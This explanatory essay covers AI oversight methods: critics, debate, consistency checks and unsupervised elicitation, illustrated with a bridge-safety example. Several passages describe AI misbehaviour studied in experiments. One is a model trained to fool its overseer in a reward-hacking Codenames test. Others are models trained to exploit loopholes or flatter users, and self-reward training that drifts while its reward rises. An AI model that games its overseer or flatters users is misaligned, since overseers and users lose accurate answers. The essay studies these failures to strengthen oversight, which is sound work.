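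That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows half the answers to a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 75%. The model also scores 75%. If the person relies on the model only for the unknown half, the combined score is 50% + 37.5% = 87.5%, even though the person caught none of the model's mistakes. The advantage disappears when the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in a second test, about long stories that nobody had time to read, so trust may explain only part of the original result.

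They also had 106 people answer 48 questions each on surgery, law and Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The half who also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others and 75% for GPT-4 itself. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, often because they had found nothing that contradicted it. The experiment tested only simple forms of help, so it is not evidence against debate or critics in general.

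Overseers can guard against this by reporting the judge's accuracy separately for questions that the overseen model gets wrong, where accepting its answers scores zero. They can also ask judges for their opinion before the trial begins, as Carro and colleagues did in their debate experiment. This let them count how many people the debate corrected and how many it misled.

A tougher test is to train the model to fool its overseer. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a simplified version of the word game Codenames, with six good words and four bad ones. A language model gives a clue, and a fixed program guesses words, starting with the closest in meaning to the clue, until it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed. The overseer, also a program, estimates this score but ignores two of the bad words, so it overrates some clues.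 The researchers rewarded the model according to the overseer's estimate, and in some runs added a bonus for clues that this overseer rated more highly than a flawless overseer would.

The bonus cut the true score from 2.78 to 1.73, while the overseer's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. When a critic pointed out bad words for the overseer to compare with the clue, the true score fell only from 2.95 to 2.87, and 91% of the overseer's verdicts were right with or without the bonus. The critic helped less when the overseer looked at every word but underestimated how close two of the bad ones were to the clue. The bonus then reduced correct verdicts from 72% to 65%. A critic can thus make up for what a judge overlooks, but a judge who misjudges evidence will still do so when a critic points it out.

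A commenter pointed out that the game is an easy test for critics, because it gives them little opportunity to raise a convincing objection to a good clue, while arguments about bridges give them many. Overseers could run the same trial on engineering questions with known answers, giving the bonus to the overseen model in some runs and to the critics in others. The smaller the bonus needed to make the judge's verdicts diverge from the known answers, the weaker the market.

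### Signs of a failing market

Overseers should repeat these tests whenever they retrain or replace a model. Elasky and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise, so old results may overstate or understate how well the market finds errors.

| Sign of failure | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Critics overlook one type of error | Catch rate for planted errors, by type and severity |
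| Critics hold back errors they can find | Planted errors that only a fresh copy of the critic reports |
| Critics are too alike | Two-critic estimate for planted errors, compared with the number planted |
| Critics report without reading carefully | Pass rate on random spot checks, compared with guessing |
| The judge rewards false claims | Share of claims upheld among those that experts find to be false |
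| The judge simply trusts the overseen model | Judge's accuracy on questions the model gets wrong |
| Lying pays as well as telling the truth | Agent score difference close to zero |
| The judge is easy to exploit | Gap between the judge's score and the true score when fooling the judge earns a bonus |

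## What it shows when critics find nothing to exploit

Suppose the critics have done well in all these tests, and then a month passes in which none of them files a successful claim about the bridge. The overseers know only that able critics looked for contradictions and found none, not that the model's answers are right.

### Which answer to change

They learn more from an upheld claim. The two 60% answers prove that at least one is wrong and, by the theorem on avoidable losses, that the model could have had a lower penalty whether or not the bridge failed. But the contradiction doesn't show which answer to change. If the model keeps its 60% for no failure and lowers its chance of failure to 40%, the answers add up to 100%. If the bridge then fails, the total Brier penalty is 0.72 instead of 0.52, so removing the contradiction has made the answers worse.

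*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a training method with the same ambiguity. The method rewards a model when its stated rules predict its behavior. In one example, the model's stated rule implied it would refuse a request, but it complied. Training can remove the mismatch by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule, and the consistency score is high either way. Someone who cares about safety would have to specify which should change.

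### Wrong answers that fit together

Let P be the statement that the bridge will stand for 50 years, and suppose P is false. One model answers 90% for P and 10% for not-P. Its penalty is 0.9² + (1 − 0.1)² = 1.62, and critics earn nothing because the answers add up to 100%. Another model gives both statements 60%. Its penalty is 0.6² + (1 − 0.6)² = 0.52, less than a third as much, but critics can profit from its answers.

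The table splits each penalty into the squared distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent answers, which critics can prove, and the rest, which depends on what happens to the bridge.

| Answers on P and not-P | Part that critics can prove | Part that depends on the truth | Total if P is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
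| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Even a model that gives 90% to both statements loses only about half as much as the coherent model that is confidently wrong.

Even a better critic can't find a bet that makes money in every outcome if the model's answers agree with some probability distribution. The model sells every ticket at its average value under that distribution, so the profit from any bet, averaged over outcomes with the same weights, is zero. A bet that averages zero can't make money in every outcome. This is true however far the distribution is from the facts. For example, a model could describe an imaginary bridge made of better steel than the real one, and critics would find nothing to exploit as long as it described the same imaginary bridge every time.

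Coherent answers can also be true on average but unhelpful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b) (lower is better). If 5% of bridges of this type fail, a model that assigns each of them a 5% chance of failure has an expected score of only 0.0475 and never contradicts itself, but its answers don't help anyone decide which bridges to repair.

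### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

In practice, it may be hard to give many wrong answers that are all consistent with each other. If so, consistency could be a useful sign of accuracy, though not a guarantee. Andrews and Sarkar found a link between consistency and accuracy in forecasts of share returns. Paleka and colleagues looked for the same link in answers to questions about public events whose outcomes they could look up.

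For each check, they compared the average guaranteed profit against each forecaster with that forecaster's Brier score. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger contradictions also made worse forecasts. The last column of the table shows whether a forecaster could pass the check by answering 50% to every question.

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions | Passed by always saying 50%? |
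|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Conditional chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Splitting "A or B" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And/or | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

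On the news questions, the three checks that correlate most strongly with accuracy are the three that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50%. Such a forecaster fails the conditional rule, for example, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Checks that a forecaster can't pass with vague answers may therefore be better indicators of accuracy, although the "A or B" check did poorly on the other set of questions.

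These figures come from at most 14 forecasters, several of which were the same model with and without written reasoning. Even if all 14 were independent, the true value behind the −0.36 could be between about −0.75 and 0.21, so it is not good evidence that consistency on negations goes with worse forecasts. The range for the 0.92 is about 0.76 to 0.97, but 0.92 is the highest of 20 results, so luck may have inflated it.

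Paleka and colleagues say that part of the link between consistency and forecasting accuracy exists because better models tend to be better at everything. The forecasters' Brier scores also correlated with their error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correlations were 0.55 for forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all the consistency checks together. An overseer who only wanted to rank these forecasters could have used MMLU and learned nearly as much. The paper's frequentist consistency metric had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. But the researchers also cite a 2023 study by Harsh Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on questions about common misconceptions.

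The overseers of the bridge model already have their model and need to know whether a particular answer is right. A correlation across forecasters doesn't show that one forecaster's consistent answers are more accurate than its inconsistent ones.

### When consistency becomes the goal

Nobody had trained those forecasters to pass the checks. Paleka and colleagues also built a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that does optimise for consistency, by arbitraging a model's answers against each other. It prompts GPT-4o-mini with the original question and one or more related questions, calculates the coherent probabilities that a critic would choose, and returns the one for the original question. It can apply the same correction to its own output several times.

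The table shows results on news questions after four rounds of correction. The middle columns give the average guaranteed profit for a critic.

| Rule used for the correction | Negation | Conditional probability | All checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
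| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation removed most of the profit on negations, but it doubled the profit on conditional probabilities and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for paraphrases or expected evidence improved accuracy slightly, but there was no reliable gain overall.

This result is compatible with the theorem on avoidable losses, which is about the total penalty for all the contradictory answers. The Brier scores cover only the original questions. Suppose a model gives P 80% and not-P 50%, and P is true. The correction changes these to 67% and 33%. The total penalty falls from 0.29 to 0.22, but the penalty on the original question rises from 0.04 to 0.11. If a model is worse at answering negated questions, correcting for negation will carry some of those errors into its answers to the original ones.

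Yuan and colleagues found a similar imbalance, though their revised forecasts improved on both kinds of question. The Brier penalty fell by 20% on the negated questions, about twice as much as on the originals. They also scored the model's accuracy during training, so it could not succeed just by being consistent.

ArbitrageForecaster might have worked better using all ten checks at once, since many rules are harder to satisfy than a few without an accurate picture of the world. But one round of all ten takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies the number by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model. Training the model to be consistent avoids this cost, but it may not stay consistent on new cases. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that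 judge models fine-tuned on consistent examples tended to do poorly on scenarios outside the training set.

Training a model against critics also changes how much overseers can learn when the critics find nothing. Suppose a model is right about 70% of topics. Critics find a contradiction in 10% of the topics it is right about, because of small slips, and in 60% of those it is wrong about. When they find nothing, the chance that the model is right rises from 70% to 84%. Now suppose training teaches the model to make its wrong answers consistent, so that critics find contradictions in only 15% of the topics it is wrong about. When they find nothing, the chance then rises only to 71%. Training might also have made the model right more often, but overseers can't learn that from the critics' failure to find a contradiction.

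### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A simple way to train a model for consistency is to ask it the same question several times and reward the answers that match the majority. *Co-RL* (2026) proves, in a simplified version of this training, that the method strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. The model therefore becomes more accurate if it starts out right more than half the time, and less accurate if it starts out right less than half the time. For a model that is right 60% of the time, at least two of three answers will be right 65% of the time. For a model that is right 40% of the time, that figure is only 35%.

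The method is therefore least reliable on the questions where overseers most need help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions where the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. Its remedy is to check answers with an outside tool and give those that pass more weight in the vote.

According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), earlier studies found that the reward can keep rising while accuracy falls, until the model gives the same answer to every problem. In one of those studies, training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently failed in this way with 512 or more. The paper's explanation is that a change affecting all answers the same way, such as a preference for a certain number, earns reward on every problem at once, while learning to solve one problem earns reward only on that problem.

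Taking more samples doesn't necessarily help. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), 16 or more attempts per question made several such methods collapse sooner. One method stayed stable but brought little improvement.

A wrong majority vote does not always harm the model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace verification, and focuses on whether the errors in the answers to a batch of questions have something in common. Errors that push the model in different directions can largely cancel out, but a shared error builds up.

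Agreement between different models is a better guide for the same reason. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) trained a model on its own solutions to mathematics problems, keeping only those whose answers matched a target. Accuracy on a separate set of problems rose by 1.5 points when the target was the model's own majority answer, 4.5 points when it was the consensus of other models, and 5.5 points when it was the correct answer. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the choice of target made little difference on a test of difficult science questions. Models can still agree on a wrong answer if they all share the same weakness.

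### Looking for the truth inside a model

Consistency might also reveal what a model knows when its answers are false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argued that truth has a structure few other features inside a model share. For example, a statement and its denial can't both be true.

Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once ending in "yes" and once in "no". The model reads both versions, and the researchers record its internal activity. A probe then turns each record into a probability that the text is true. If these are p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version, training minimises:

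[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from assigning 50% to both. The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one option, and 83.7% for probes trained with correct answers. When the researchers put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead one model, its accuracy fell from 80% to 71%, but the probe's did not fall.

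The method separates answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is true, because swapping true and false everywhere leaves the formula unchanged. The researchers reported whichever labelling was more accurate. They note that statements joined by "and" could show which labelling is correct. If A is true and B is false, then "A and B" is false. Swapping the labels would make A false and "A and B" true, which is impossible.

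A broader problem is that properties other than truth also satisfy the formula. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves this. Let h be 1 if a question has some property, such as containing the word "steel", and 0 if it doesn't. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that detects the word "steel" therefore scores perfectly.

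The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might not find them. To test this, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that the probes were supposed to classify as positive or negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes learned to detect the added word instead. When the researchers added the opinion of a made-up expert called Alice to the reviews, the probes learned to predict her opinion. A standard statistical technique with no consistency rule made similar predictions, so consistency may have contributed little to the original method's success.

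A bridge model could have the same fault if its answers reflect the design firm's beliefs. The firm's engineers have probably made those beliefs consistent, so critics would find few contradictions even if the design were unsafe.

### What a model already knows

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by adding a second requirement. Their method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that contradict each other as little as possible and that the model can predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is:

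α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

Predictability is a sum of log probabilities, and α sets its weight. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It fixes any contradictions this creates and usually keeps the change if the score improves. The table shows accuracy after training on the resulting labels.

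| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Wen and colleagues' method | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

On a fourth task, guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, the method reached about 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. This result is encouraging for overseers whose model knows more than they do.

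Wen and colleagues attribute most of their success to predictability, which depends on what the model learned from its original training text. Logical consistency contributed less, and results on misconceptions were only moderately worse without it. Its main benefit was to stop the search from giving every item the same label, which happened almost every time without it in the comparison of replies. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested simpler methods to find out which parts mattered. One of them, which has the model repeatedly relabel examples using its own previous labels, was about as accurate and used much less compute.

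*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this by proving that such methods succeed when the model's original training has already given it a good approximation of the process that produces the data. The methods can't find a concept the model doesn't have. When Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than guessing. Likewise, a bridge model trained on handbooks that overrate a steel would easily predict one inflated claim about the steel from another.

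Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested these methods in less favourable conditions. On mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions cut most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods where they have no answer key.

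Training for consistency can strengthen a fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models to misbehave and then applied seven methods that make a model agree with itself. Methods that train a model on its own labels reduced the exploitation of loopholes in 63% of runs, but reduced flattery in only 25%. In the flattery test, a user proposes a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and asks the model to confirm it. Africa and Mani suggest that flattery survives because it is a stable habit, whereas the models exploited loopholes in widely varying ways. On average, flattery did not increase in models that had already gone through ordinary training on human feedback.

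Critics can catch flattery if they vary the user's opinion. A critic might tell the model in one session that the steel is safe and in another that it isn't. If the model agrees both times, it contradicts itself. But if every question comes from engineers who believe the steel is safe, the model can flatter all of them without contradicting itself.

### Connecting answers to something checked

Consistency leads towards the truth only if overseers can check some of the answers and have rules that connect the other answers to those. Suppose the model gives a 5% chance that salt at the joints exceeds the safe limit, a 90% chance that the joints will corrode if it does, and a 10% chance that the joints will corrode. These answers are consistent. An engineer then takes a sample and finds that the salt exceeds the limit.

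Critics can now ignore every outcome in which the salt is within the limit. With β = 1, they can secure 3.00 by betting against the 5%, and also 1.02 from the other two answers, because the chance of corrosion can't now be both 90% and 10%. One sample has shown that the salt answer was far off and that at least one of the other two has to change, although nobody has checked the joints for corrosion.

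Longer chains, like Hubinger's long sums, work the same way if the answers at the ends are right and every link holds exactly. If overseers tolerate small errors, those errors can add up. Suppose a model calculates the weight of a bridge from 1,024 parts, which takes 1,023 additions, and overseers ignore errors of up to one tonne in each addition. If every addition is one tonne too low, no critic is paid, and the total is 1,023 tonnes too low.

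Where no chain exists, developers can train a model on easy questions with known answers and hope that it judges truth the same way on hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe to recognise correct comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, and then used it to detect malicious computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe rated a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time, but with an 8-billion-parameter model, only 67%. Training on known answers helped, but it didn't guarantee that the probe would work on the harder task.

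Mathematical claims can be checked much more reliably. Programs such as Lean verify every step of a formal proof by fixed rules, so a persuasive argument can't influence the result. If a model gives a theorem a 30% chance of being true and a critic submits a proof that Lean accepts, the critic can earn log(1/0.3) = 1.20 without a judge. Logical induction uses a stream of such proofs for the same purpose.

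A checked proof shows only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. An engineer could use Lean to prove that the stress on a bridge joint stays below a safe level as long as no lorry weighs more than 40 tonnes. If drivers ignore the weight limit, or the formula describes the wrong joint, the proof remains valid but the bridge may fail.

### What each kind of settlement certifies

| Settlement | What it certifies | Main assumptions | What it leaves open |
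|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on stated probabilities | At least one answer is wrong, and the model could have avoided some loss | The questions are related as the critic claims | Which answer is wrong |
| Ruling after a debate | The judge found one side's case stronger | The judge upholds true claims more often than false ones | Errors that both sides or the judge share |
| Stable prediction of the judge's opinion | No argument the critics can find would change it | Critics are able and don't plan ahead | Whether the judge's opinion is true |
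| Peer prediction | Critics' reports help to predict one another | Critics don't collude, and the probabilities are up to date | Errors that critics share |
| Self-resolving market | The last forecaster's view after seeing many reports | The reports contain independent information | Everyone repeating the same wrong forecast |
| Evidence market | Which answer the accepted evidence favours | The AI judge filters evidence well | Missing evidence and how much each piece should count |
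| Comparison with a trusted answer | Whether that answer is right | The trusted answer is right | Answers that nobody compared |
| Chain of simpler questions | The final answer is right | The ends are right and every link is exact | Questions that have no such chain |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | The checker works correctly | Whether the statement and assumptions fit the real bridge |
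| No successful claim | Critics reported no contradiction that earned a payment | Critics are able, varied and honest | Coherent errors and questions that nobody asked |

How much overseers can learn from critics finding no errors therefore depends on the question. If critics find nothing wrong with the bridge's calculated weight, that is strong evidence that the figure is right, because engineers can weigh the parts and check the addition. Finding no errors in a prediction that the bridge will stand for 50 years is weaker evidence, because the outcome depends on future traffic, weather and repairs that nobody can measure yet. Critics can make the model's answers about these conditions agree, but a consistent forecast of light traffic can still be wrong.
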